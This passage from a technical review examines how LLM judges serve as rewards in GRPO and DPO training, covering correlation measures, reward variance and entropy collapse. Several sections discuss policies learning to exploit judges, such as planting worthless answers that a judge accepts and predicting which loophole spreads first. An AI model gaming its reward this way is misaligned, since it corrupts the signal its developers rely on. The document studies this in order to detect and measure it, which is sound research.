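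Relative-reward training cannot use that agreement, because GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. In the idealised model, the immediate change in average true quality on a prompt is proportional to the covariance between quality and advantage, which equals

(within-prompt Pearson correlation) × (standard deviation of true quality among the answers).

The policy's initial rate of improvement depends on the judge's within-prompt correlation with the truth, not on the pooled correlation. If the spread of quality is the same on every prompt, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 initially improves the policy at 27% of the rate of a perfect judge.

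Landesberg ran no training. The study covers a single choice among existing answers by a frozen judge, and Landesberg explicitly excludes repeated optimisation from its scope. The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlation seems robust. On 500 prompts, the pooled correlation was higher for all five judges compared. The figures ranged from 0.87 against 0.70 for GPT-5.2 to 0.31 against 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B. On 512 mathematics problems with right-or-wrong labels, they were 0.38 and 0.30, closer together because most of the variance in correctness lay within problems.

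The test that most resembles training used four samples from one model for each prompt. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and the judge recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. These values are very uncertain because the test had 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2's scores as a proxy for the truth.

The within-prompt correlation is undefined when all eight answers to a problem are correct or all are wrong. If those groups are left out, the average covers a different set of problems as the policy improves. Landesberg's method avoids this by subtracting each prompt's averages and then computing one correlation over all the deviations.

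### A fixed set of answers or the current ones

Using a fixed set of answers requires less labeling, because the same labels can be reused throughout a training run. If the judge is co-trained, any change in the correlation means that the judge has changed. The correlation only needs to be measured once if the judge is frozen, since its scores on those answers stay the same.

Developers often use a fixed set of examples to choose the judge before training. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) compared three candidate judges on 200 cases rated by three legal experts, using Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, and picked the one that agreed with the experts most closely. The policy model had produced the material that the experts rated, so the correlations measured the judge's accuracy on that model's work, but only until training changed the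 model. Such a check may or may not predict the outcome of training.

An on-policy correlation also responds to changes in the policy, and it needs fresh labels at every checkpoint where it is measured. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) illustrates why it matters to use the current policy's answers. In its system, one model reads eight answers to a prompt and writes weighted yes/no criteria. A second, frozen model applies them, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

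After one round of policy training, the researchers trained one policy further on scores from the old criteria-writer and another on scores from a version retrained on the improved policy's answers. The second policy gained more on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that the old criteria either no longer separated the new answers or separated them by noise. Other language models graded those benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the second policy had partly learned to write answers that such judges generally score highly.

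### All answers or only the top-scored ones

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the judge's mistakes among them matter more than its mistakes among low-scoring answers. An overall rank correlation weights both equally.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, report a measure of agreement that covers only the highest-scoring answers. They reconstruct the reward that a language model was trained on by comparing the model's answers with those it gave before training. To test the method, they trained models on five known reward models and compared each reconstruction with the original. The top 10% of answers under the two rewards overlapped by 91.1% on average, and Spearman's rho averaged 0.865.

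These figures compare one model's scores with another's and don't use human labels. Researchers can compute the same top-tenth overlap between a judge's scores and truth labels, and the overall correlation does not determine it. If both scores were normally distributed, the average Pearson correlation of 0.885 that Beigi and colleagues report would imply an overlap of only about 67%, so their reconstructions were more accurate at the top than the correlation alone would suggest. Under the same assumption, if a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the truth, only 47% of the items in its top tenth would belong there.

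Even the top tenth can be too broad to show an error at the very top. In the 100-answer example, where the judge gives the worst answer the highest score, nine of the judge's top ten answers are truly in the top ten, an overlap of 90%. For the top 1%, the overlap is zero. A wrongly included answer also lowers the overlap by the same amount whether it just missed the true top tenth or is worthless. Averaging the true quality of the judge's top-scored answers would distinguish these cases.

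An ordinary correlation among the top-scored answers is of limited use because it falls when the answers are more alike, even if the judge is no worse. For example, if the judge's scores and the true scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.71 over all answers, the correlation is only about 0.38 among the tenth that the judge scores highest. The same effect can lower the correlation during training as the answers become more alike.

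### When the answers grow alike

Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If true quality has a standard deviation of s, the Pearson correlation between score and truth is

r = s / √(s² + 1).

When true quality and the judge's errors have equal spread (s = 1), the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is 0.71. If the spread of true quality halves while the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.45. For normally distributed values, Spearman's rho falls from 0.69 to 0.43 and Kendall's tau from 0.50 to 0.30. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

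Older automatic metrics show the same effect. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference. It found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgements was near zero when the comparison included only systems with the small score differences common in practice. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) split multimedia recordings into quality bands and found that Pearson and Spearman correlations within the bands differed considerably from those across the whole dataset.

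In Landesberg's data, adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, even though GPT-5's ability to tell the original four answers apart did not change.

The DynamicRubric paper builds its method on the premise that a policy's sampled answers become closer in quality as training improves the policy. It does not present this as a measured result. The premise is plausible when quality has a ceiling. In the control version of the 100-answer example, where the judge is right about every answer, the standard deviation of true quality falls from 0.29 at the start to 0.10 at b = 10, as the policy concentrates on the best answers. Without a ceiling, the spread need not narrow. For example, if quality and error are normally distributed, training in the idealised model shifts their averages but leaves their spreads unchanged.

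When answers are simply right or wrong, the spread depends on the share that are correct and is widest when that share is half. For example, the judge from the confusion matrix accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its MCC is 0.62 when 60% of the answers are correct, but 0.49 when 90% are.

The same effect can also hide a problem. When only 10% of the answers are correct, this judge's MCC is 0.375. Suppose training raises the share of correct answers to 60% while the judge's false-positive rate climbs from 30% to 50%. The MCC rises to 0.45, so the judge appears to have improved even though it now accepts a much larger share of the wrong answers.

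### Telling the two causes apart

A correlation of 0.45 could mean that the answers have become more similar in quality or that the judge has become less accurate on them. Measuring the judge's error among answers of similar true quality distinguishes these two causes. At each checkpoint, one groups the current answers by true quality and, within each group, computes the mean and standard deviation of the judge's score minus the true quality. If the score and the true quality are on different scales, one can use the judge's score alone. The table shows the results for the simple model.

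| Situation | Spread of true quality | Correlation | Average error at matched quality | Spread of error at matched quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers grow alike | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge's errors double | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy exploits the judge's errors (b = 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

When there is an answer key, the two bands are the correct and the incorrect answers, so the false-negative and false-positive rates already measure error at matched quality. This is another reason to plot both rates beside the MCC.

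A simpler check predicts the correlation from the spread alone. If the correlation was r at the start and the spread of true quality has changed by a factor u, an equally accurate judge should now have a correlation of

r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²).

For r = 0.71 and u = 0.5, this gives 0.45. A measured value well below the prediction suggests that the judge has become less accurate on the current answers.

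Researchers could also resample the later answers to match the first ones in their mix of quality, then recompute the correlation. But a trained policy may rarely write poor answers, which leaves few to resample, and labeling each quality band uses up some of a limited supply of labels.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with noisy human ratings. If the error in the ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect judge's correlation with them falls from 0.89 to 0.71 when the standard deviation of true quality falls from 1 to 0.5.

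Sorting answers by noisy ratings is also misleading, because some answers reach a high band only through a lucky rating. Among answers rated 1 point above average, an unchanged judge would score 0.8 above average before the spread halves and 0.5 afterwards. Answer keys largely avoid this problem, and the average error over all answers avoids it if the raters' errors cancel out.

Judges may also be more accurate in some score ranges than in others. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compared a group of judges with participants' own ratings of 64 support conversations. Spearman's rho was 0.40 overall, but agreement was better in the upper half of the judges' scores. The correlation can therefore change when a policy moves from one range to another, even if the spread of quality stays the same.

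When restriction of range lowers the correlation, the judge hasn't become worse, but the policy does learn more slowly. In the expression for GRPO, the rate of improvement is the correlation times the spread of true quality. When the spread halves, this product falls from 0.71 to 0.22.

DynamicRubric tries to counter this by rewarding its criteria-writer for criteria that some of the eight answers meet and others don't. Swapping every yes and no about whether an answer meets a criterion would reverse the ranking but leave this reward unchanged. DynamicRubric therefore adds a second reward for agreeing with known rankings of other answers. The criteria-writer trained on both rewards averaged 58.1% on six tests of judging, compared with 56.9% without the known rankings and 52.7% without the reward for separating answers.

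### What a correlation leaves out

Correlation can't show that a judge scores too high on average, because adding the same amount to every score leaves every correlation unchanged. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot for students, a GPT-5.4 judge gave answers an average of 1.44 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2, while human raters gave them 1.24. A constant upward offset does no harm in GRPO, where it cancels, but it makes the policy look better than it is.

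The last row of the table above shows a more serious case, in which training itself causes the offset. Since the score is quality plus error, the policy moves equally towards answers with high quality and answers that the judge overrates. With normal distributions and b = 1, true quality rises by 1 while the judge's average score rises by 2. Half of the rise in score is therefore error, yet the correlation on the current answers is still 0.71.

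The policy can exploit an error in this way only if the judge repeats it. Some of the disagreement between judge and truth may be random variation from one scoring to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score the same answers 50 times each and found that 44.7% of the variance in the scores came from this noise. This noise lowers the correlation, but training cannot systematically favour answers that the judge happened to score highly once. Averaging several scores for each answer removes much of the noise, so the correlation then mainly reflects errors that the policy could learn to exploit.

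A correlation also reveals little about errors confined to rare answers, like the single wrong score in the 100-answer example. The measures for right-or-wrong truth have the same weakness. The judge accepted 12 of the 40 wrong answers in the confusion matrix. These could be 12 unrelated errors, or they could all contain the same reassuring phrase. The false-positive rate is 30% either way, but only the second case would let the policy learn a single habit that fools the judge on many problems.

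## Whether agreement measured before training predicts what training does

Developers usually pick a judge before training starts by checking its scores against labels on a fixed set of answers. For reward models, the standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Without ties, accuracy equals (Kendall's tau + 1)/2, so the judge of the five short stories, with a tau of 0.40, has an accuracy of 70%.

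By 2024 researchers had reason to doubt that this figure predicts the results of training well. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for a better predictor. They trained policies on different reward models, collected human preferences between the results on a large crowdsourcing platform, and checked which of 12 metrics across 12 domains best matched those preferences.

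Reward models' scores on different fixed test sets are strongly correlated. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared five benchmark scores for 17 reward models and found Pearson correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between different benchmarks. A judge that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on the others, but all of them could still predict the results of training poorly.

### Why an accurate judge can train a policy slowly

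Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, therefore study reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores across the policy's answers to a prompt. The simple model of training above shows why it matters. True quality changes at the rate Cov(q, J), and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

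|Cov(q, J)| ≤ (standard deviation of q) × (standard deviation of J).

If a judge gives all answers nearly the same score, training on those scores hardly changes true quality, even if the judge ranks the answers perfectly. Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often, and two judges score them as follows.

| True quality | Narrow judge | Wide judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
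| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

The narrow judge orders all six pairs correctly. The wide judge reverses two of them, so its accuracy is 67%. But the covariance between judge score and true quality is 0.0025 for the narrow judge and 0.03 for the wide one, so the wide judge initially improves the policy 12 times as fast. At an optimisation pressure of b = 10, average true quality has risen from 0.500 to 0.525 with the narrow judge and to 0.617 with the wide one.

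Which judge is better depends on how long training lasts. The wide judge is better at first, but the answer it scores highest has a true quality of only 0.6, so the policy's true quality peaks at about 0.618 and then falls back towards 0.6. From about b = 42 the narrow judge produces the better policy, and it eventually leads the policy to the best answer.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, which makes the narrow judge's four scores as far apart as a perfect judge's, but this does not always remove the problem. If the judge reports its scores to one decimal place, all four become 0.5 and there are no differences to rescale. Rescaling also magnifies any random variation in the scoring, and variation of 0.02 is enough to scramble the narrow judge's order.

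Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for policies that, like language models, choose each token from a softmax distribution. The time needed to raise the average of any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the judge's reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes that bound ten times larger. A small variance makes the gradient small and also keeps the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. Since reward variance depends on which answers the policy writes, the best judge for one policy may be a poor one for another.

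They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on six judges, with a separate reward model as the gold judge. Five were ordinary reward models, trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a standard dataset. The sixth kept the gold judge's ordering but had much smaller gaps between scores. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold score had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

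The negative correlations are weaker evidence against accuracy than they seem. The sixth judge was designed to have perfect accuracy and the lowest reward variance, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship depends on which judges are included. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the other five judges identically, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. Accuracy on the dataset's answers, the figure most like a benchmark score, ranks them in nearly the opposite order, with a Spearman's rho of −0.9. The judge with the highest accuracy on the dataset, 76.2%, scored only 58.7% on answers from the policy it was about to train.

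Reward variance correlated even more strongly, at 0.98, with the rise in the score used for training. This is expected because, in the simple model, the slope of the judge's average score is exactly Var(J). Reward variance can be computed without labels, so it can indicate how fast a policy will move but not whether its answers will improve. In longer runs with the imperfect judges, the gold score levelled off sooner than when the gold judge supplied the reward, and it sometimes fell.

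### Errors that help and errors that wait

In a follow-up from the same group, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) dropped the purpose-built judge and trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of benchmark scores. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This is stronger evidence against relying on accuracy than the 2025 correlations.

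Their explanation is that errors differ in how much they affect training. Ordinary policy gradient pushes each answer in proportion to both its probability and its advantage, so a common answer can gain on a rarer one that scores higher. The idealised model omits this effect because natural policy gradient cancels the probability factor. Suppose a rare answer is worth 1, a common one 0.8 and everything else −1. With a perfectly accurate judge, the policy first settles on the common answer and may stay there for a very long time. If the judge wrongly gives the common answer −1, the policy goes straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this mistake grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer.

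They also prove that, for a limited time, errors on improbable answers have little effect. But the probability below which an answer's error is negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The single wrong score among 100 answers was an error on an improbable answer.

Their modified accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse answer still scores below the policy's current average, since training would not normally reinforce those answers. It usually predicted the outcome better than plain accuracy, but also stayed below 0.4.

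### Finer scores that are less accurate

The form of a judge's verdict can change both accuracy and the spread of the scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of weighted criteria. For each criterion, a judge gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10.

They measured the tie rate (the share of answer pairs in a GRPO group that receive identical rewards) and the uniformity rate (the share of groups in which every answer receives the same reward). If six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 53.6%. The group is not uniform, so the policy can still learn to avoid the two low-scoring answers, but it can't learn which of the other six is best.

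Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven. With the stronger, 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings, but the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. They also made this judge more likely to accept criteria that the answer had not met.

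The differences between policies were small, and many were within the variation between runs. The largest difference in favour of ratings was 0.032, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Ratings were more repeatable than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings, which may explain part of their advantage. The same large model graded the trained policies and supplied one of the three votes behind each accuracy label. The study is decent evidence that fewer ties can compensate for lower accuracy, but it doesn't isolate ties as the cause.

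### Two tests with opposite results

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied story writing, where no program can check an answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, then used its labels to train smaller judges, some that give a verdict immediately and some that reason in writing first. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the others at every size.

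The researchers then trained policies with online DPO (direct preference optimisation). The policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges without reasoning, which had been less accurate, produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. Narrow score gaps can't explain the reversal, because DPO uses only the choice between the two stories.

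The two types of judge also differed in how they were trained. Comparing checkpoints of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge avoids this difficulty. The checkpoint from step 250, with an accuracy of 79.2%, trained a better policy than the one from step 300, with 82.3%. Training a judge of this size and type raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, and this much larger gap did predict which policy would reach the higher peak rating. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked higher, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501 Elo, below the 542 of the policy that learned from the untrained judge.

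All these ratings come from a gold judge that also answers without reasoning, so it may favor the same outputs as the judges that appear better. When a different model compared the policies' outputs, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show which policies are better.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' accuracy did predict the outcome of training. The judges view screenshots of an agent operating a phone and decide whether it completed its task. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, using four sources of reward and three runs for each. One source was a rule-based program, and the other three were language models given the same judging prompt.

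| Source of reward | Accuracy against human labels | Best success rate, easy tasks | Success rate, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The two judges with equal accuracy made different errors. GPT-5.2 had higher precision, meaning that more of the attempts it accepted were real successes (93.7%, compared with 80.2% for Qwen). The agent trained with GPT-5.2 as its judge did better, which fits the earlier evidence that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. But the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the final checkpoint, so the advantage may come from having picked the best checkpoint.

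Across 30 judges, precision had a correlation of 0.00 with how well a judge ranked agents by their success rate. F1, which combines precision with the share of real successes the judge accepts, had a correlation of 0.90. This doesn't show that F1 is a good guide to choosing a reward, because the correlation concerns ranking agents rather than training them.

### Comparing the conflicting results

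| Study | Task | Main difference between judges | Source of the final score | Did higher accuracy go with a better policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | General requests | Training data, spread of scores | Gold reward model | No |
| Shang and colleagues | General requests | 13 different reward models | Gold reward model | Weakly at best |
| Zhang and colleagues | Medical and scientific questions | Form of the verdict | Larger language model | Often not |
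| Raychev and colleagues | Stories | Reasoning and training method | Gold judge | Usually not |
| Wang and colleagues | Phone tasks | Underlying model | Rule-based checker | Yes |

The phone tasks differ from the others in ways that make accuracy more likely to predict training results. Success there is a matter of fact, the accuracy figures come from the same environment as the training, and the language-model judges share a prompt and all answer yes or no. A judge that answers yes or no can't rank attempts correctly while giving them nearly equal scores. The signal GRPO receives depends on the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates and on how often it accepts, and accuracy summarises the two error rates fairly well. Still, the comparison covers only four sources of reward, and the top one is the same kind of checker that marked the final results.

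Agreement measured before training is reasonable evidence for choosing among judges of the same kind, provided the labelled answers come from the policy about to be trained. It can also rule out a judge that barely beats chance. It is a poor basis for choosing between judges with 79% and 82% agreement, or between judges that produce their scores in different ways.

### When the answers are newer than the judge

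Any agreement figure measured before training applies to the answers that existed then. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately judges assess answers from better models. They trained judges to pick the correct solution from a pair of solutions to an olympiad-style mathematics problem. The training solutions came from older models that solve about 25% of such problems, and the test solutions came either from those models or from newer ones that solve about 45%.

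The judges were less accurate on the newer models' solutions for every combination of three base models and three training methods. At least part of this loss came from outdated training data, because judges retrained on the newer solutions did better on them in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Errors in the newer solutions may also be harder to spot. Nearly all the judges also did worse on problems they had not seen in training, so a test set that reuses training problems will overstate their accuracy.

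The study did not train a policy. Its newer models were better at mathematics, but they had not been rewarded for fooling these judges. A policy trained on a judge's rewards is rewarded when it fools that judge, so accuracy could fall further during training than it did in the study.

### Predicting which error a policy exploits, and when

Some measurements made before training can predict when exploitation starts, but they have to cover the policy as well as the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 known types of worthless answer that judges sometimes mark as correct. For each type, they multiplied how often the starting policy writes it by how often the judge accepts it, and then by the number of answers per training step. They call the result exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded answers of that type at each step.

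Suppose each step has 256 answers. If one type makes up 4% of them and the judge wrongly accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 6.1 rewarded answers per step. If another type makes up 1% and the judge wrongly accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is 2.3. If exploitation rises sharply after roughly 400 rewarded answers, the first type reaches that number in about 65 steps and the second in about 174, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

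The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote such answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 samples), so the researchers introduced them through a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges on mathematics problems. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first type to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The type with the highest false-positive rate spread first in only six.

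On the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure separated exploited types from the rest with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. The judge's overall accuracy had an AUC of 0.379, below the 0.5 expected by chance. One judge with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) of 0.979 was open to exploitation in all three of its runs on hard problems, while another with 0.933 was open to it in only one.

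The number of training steps before exploitation began was close to inversely proportional to exposure. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten further runs, and in nine they correctly predicted the type of error and a time window that contained the onset. They could not have made these predictions from overall accuracy, which is a single number for each judge, because policies that initially differed only in random seed and the mix of planted answers came to exploit different errors in the same judge, at different times.

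Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group and gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems.

These predictions required a list of the judge's errors in advance. In three control runs without planted answers, no error took off within 300 steps, so the method is untested on errors that a policy discovers by itself. It also predicts only the first error to take off. In three of the six runs with just two types of planted answer, the other type, which the judge accepted more often, had replaced the first by step 300.

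## Policy entropy and its collapse

Measuring policy entropy requires neither truth labels nor the list of the judge's errors needed to predict which one a policy will exploit. A fast fall in entropy towards zero, known as entropy collapse, is easy to spot on a chart. But entropy also falls in successful runs that use no judge, so it is harder to tell what a collapse implies about the judge.

### Tokens, answers and results

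A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p(v), which depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. The token entropy at that position is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

The entropy at a position is zero if the next token is certain and 0.69 nats (log 2) if two tokens are equally likely. Training charts usually show the average over all positions in the latest batch of answers. Sampling determines which positions enter the average, but the entropy at each position is exact because the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

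Answer entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over complete answers. It equals the sum of the token entropies along an answer, averaged over the policy's samples. Result entropy treats all answers with the same conclusion as one outcome. For a mathematics problem, researchers can estimate it by counting how often each final number appears among sampled answers.

These quantities can differ a lot. Suppose two policies write ten-token solutions to the problem about the three people's pictures. The first always ends with the wrong answer, 31, but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at four positions. The second always uses the same words but ends with 31 half the time and the correct answer, 41, the other half.

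| Policy | Average token entropy | Answer entropy | Result entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many wordings, one result | 0.28 | 2.77 | 0 |
| One wording, two results | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first policy has four times the token entropy of the second, but all 16 of its texts contain the same wrong result. Training can reinforce 41 only with the second policy.

Counting samples gives a good estimate of result entropy but a poor one of answer entropy. If eight samples from the second policy end in 31 five times and in 41 three times, the estimated result entropy is 0.66, close to the true 0.69. Counting distinct texts in eight samples from the first policy cannot give more than log 8, or 2.08, although that policy's answer entropy is 2.77. Adding up the token entropies avoids this limit.

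Token entropy and diversity often move together. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found a strong positive correlation between entropy and the diversity of a model's responses during training. Result entropy is still worth checking, especially if a judge rewards a conclusion regardless of its wording.

### Why training lowers entropy

When the policy samples a token that has probability p and advantage A, the update changes that token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to (1 − p)A, and the logit of every other token v in proportion to −p(v)A. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse. Since the policy samples likely tokens most often, positive advantages tend to raise the logits of tokens that were already likely.

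The covariance formula derived earlier implies that entropy falls systematically only if likely tokens also tend to have higher advantages. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues identify this covariance as the driver of collapse and restrict updates on the tokens where it is highest.

*Revisiting Entropy* tested the role of positive advantages by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on tokens selected by the sign of their advantage. The model's entropy was about 0.37 nats before training, and ordinary GRPO reduced it to 0.018. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages reduced it to 0.015, while training only on those with zero or negative advantages raised it to 0.88.

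### Groups without a learning signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. This happens when all the answers are identical, but also when different answers happen to score the same. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate how often it happens with right-or-wrong rewards. If each of g answers independently earns the reward with probability p, all of them get the same reward with probability

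(1 − p)^g + p^g.

This exceeds one half when p is below 0.159 for groups of four, 0.083 for groups of eight and 0.021 for groups of 32. Doubling the group size roughly halves this threshold, so a policy that almost never succeeds gains little from somewhat larger groups.

By symmetry, most groups of eight also carry no signal when p is above 0.917. With a learned judge, p is the share of answers the judge accepts, whether or not they are correct. In one of Wang's runs, the acceptance rate reached 91%. If that judge had given only yes-or-no verdicts, at least 47% of the groups would have carried no signal. This is a minimum because the formula is convex in p, so differences between problems can only raise the percentage. A policy that has learned to fool the judge almost every time therefore stops learning for the same reason as one that solves almost every problem.

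A judge that gives finely graded scores rarely gives different texts the same score. A group of eight answers therefore loses its signal mainly when the policy produces the same text all eight times, which requires low answer entropy.

### Collapse when the reward is correct

Aphale and Liu trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter coding model on example solutions for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each version. They used unit tests instead of a learned judge, and rewarded a program only if it passed all its tests. In the table, pass@1 is the average share of sampled programs that work, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten works.

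| Passes through the examples | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | pass@1 before GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The version with the best pass@1 before reinforcement learning, which developers would normally choose, gave the worst result afterwards. The entropy figures cover only the first token of each answer, so they aren't comparable with averages over whole answers.

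Aphale and Liu explain the pattern with a cycle of five stages:

1. Long training on examples lowers entropy.
2. The eight answers in a group become nearly identical, and the success rate falls towards zero.
3. Rewards within groups stop varying.
4. The updates become negligible.
5. Leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) damage the policy further, which leads to more collapse.

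The measurements fit only part of this cycle. In one series of runs, pass@1 for the most heavily trained version fell from 0.187 before GRPO to 0.085 at step 50 and 0.020 at step 200. At 0.020, the formula implies that 85% of groups carry no signal, although Aphale and Liu calculated this share from test problems and did not count the groups in training. But more than half of the fall came before pass@1 reached the threshold of 0.083, so a missing signal in most groups can't explain that part. Identical answers don't by themselves lower the success rate either, since a policy that always writes the same program for a given problem could be right on any share of problems. The policy's pass@10 fell from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, then partly recovered to 0.331 by step 400, so learning had not stopped completely.

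Entropy before GRPO had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the best later pass@10. The correlation for pass@1 was slightly stronger, at −0.75, but in the opposite direction from what developers would expect. Results from a second model with 6.7 billion parameters show why an entropy threshold may not apply to other models. Its most heavily trained version started GRPO at 0.185 nats, only slightly above the 0.171 nats of the smaller model's version whose pass@10 peaked at just 0.608. Yet the larger model's version peaked at 0.888, in line with its less heavily trained versions. The larger model's pass@1 before GRPO was at least four times the threshold in every version.

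Raising entropy artificially didn't help either. Aphale and Liu retrained the collapsed version with label smoothing, which teaches a model to spread some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Its pass@1 before GRPO rose to 0.600, but its pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 0.214, the worst result in the study. High token entropy helps exploration only if some of the alternatives are worth trying, and most of the tokens that gained probability were presumably useless for writing programs.

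### Is collapse a sign of divergence?

The runs in *Revisiting Entropy* are a useful test because their reward came from rules that check the final answer to a mathematics problem. Under ordinary GRPO, entropy fell by about 95% while average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.0%, so an alarm based on entropy collapse would have gone off even though accuracy was improving.

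Final entropy also depended strongly on settings unrelated to the reward. GRPO normally stops increasing the probability of a well-rewarded token once it has grown by 20% during the updates on one batch. Raising that limit to 28% increased final entropy from 0.018 to 0.54 nats. Keeping the 20% limit but making one update per batch instead of four increased it to 0.12 nats. Training on less varied problems generally lowered final entropy.

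Across all the variants trained, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, a factor of about 60, while average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks ranged only from 42.2% to 45.7%. Two of the best variants had nearly equal accuracy (45.7% and 45.5%) but entropies of 0.187 and 0.017. Final entropy is therefore a very poor indicator of how much a policy has learned.

The correlation between entropy and performance changes sign from task to task. The table gives Spearman's rho for entropy against average accuracy over 64 samples and against the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

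| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with solving at least once |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
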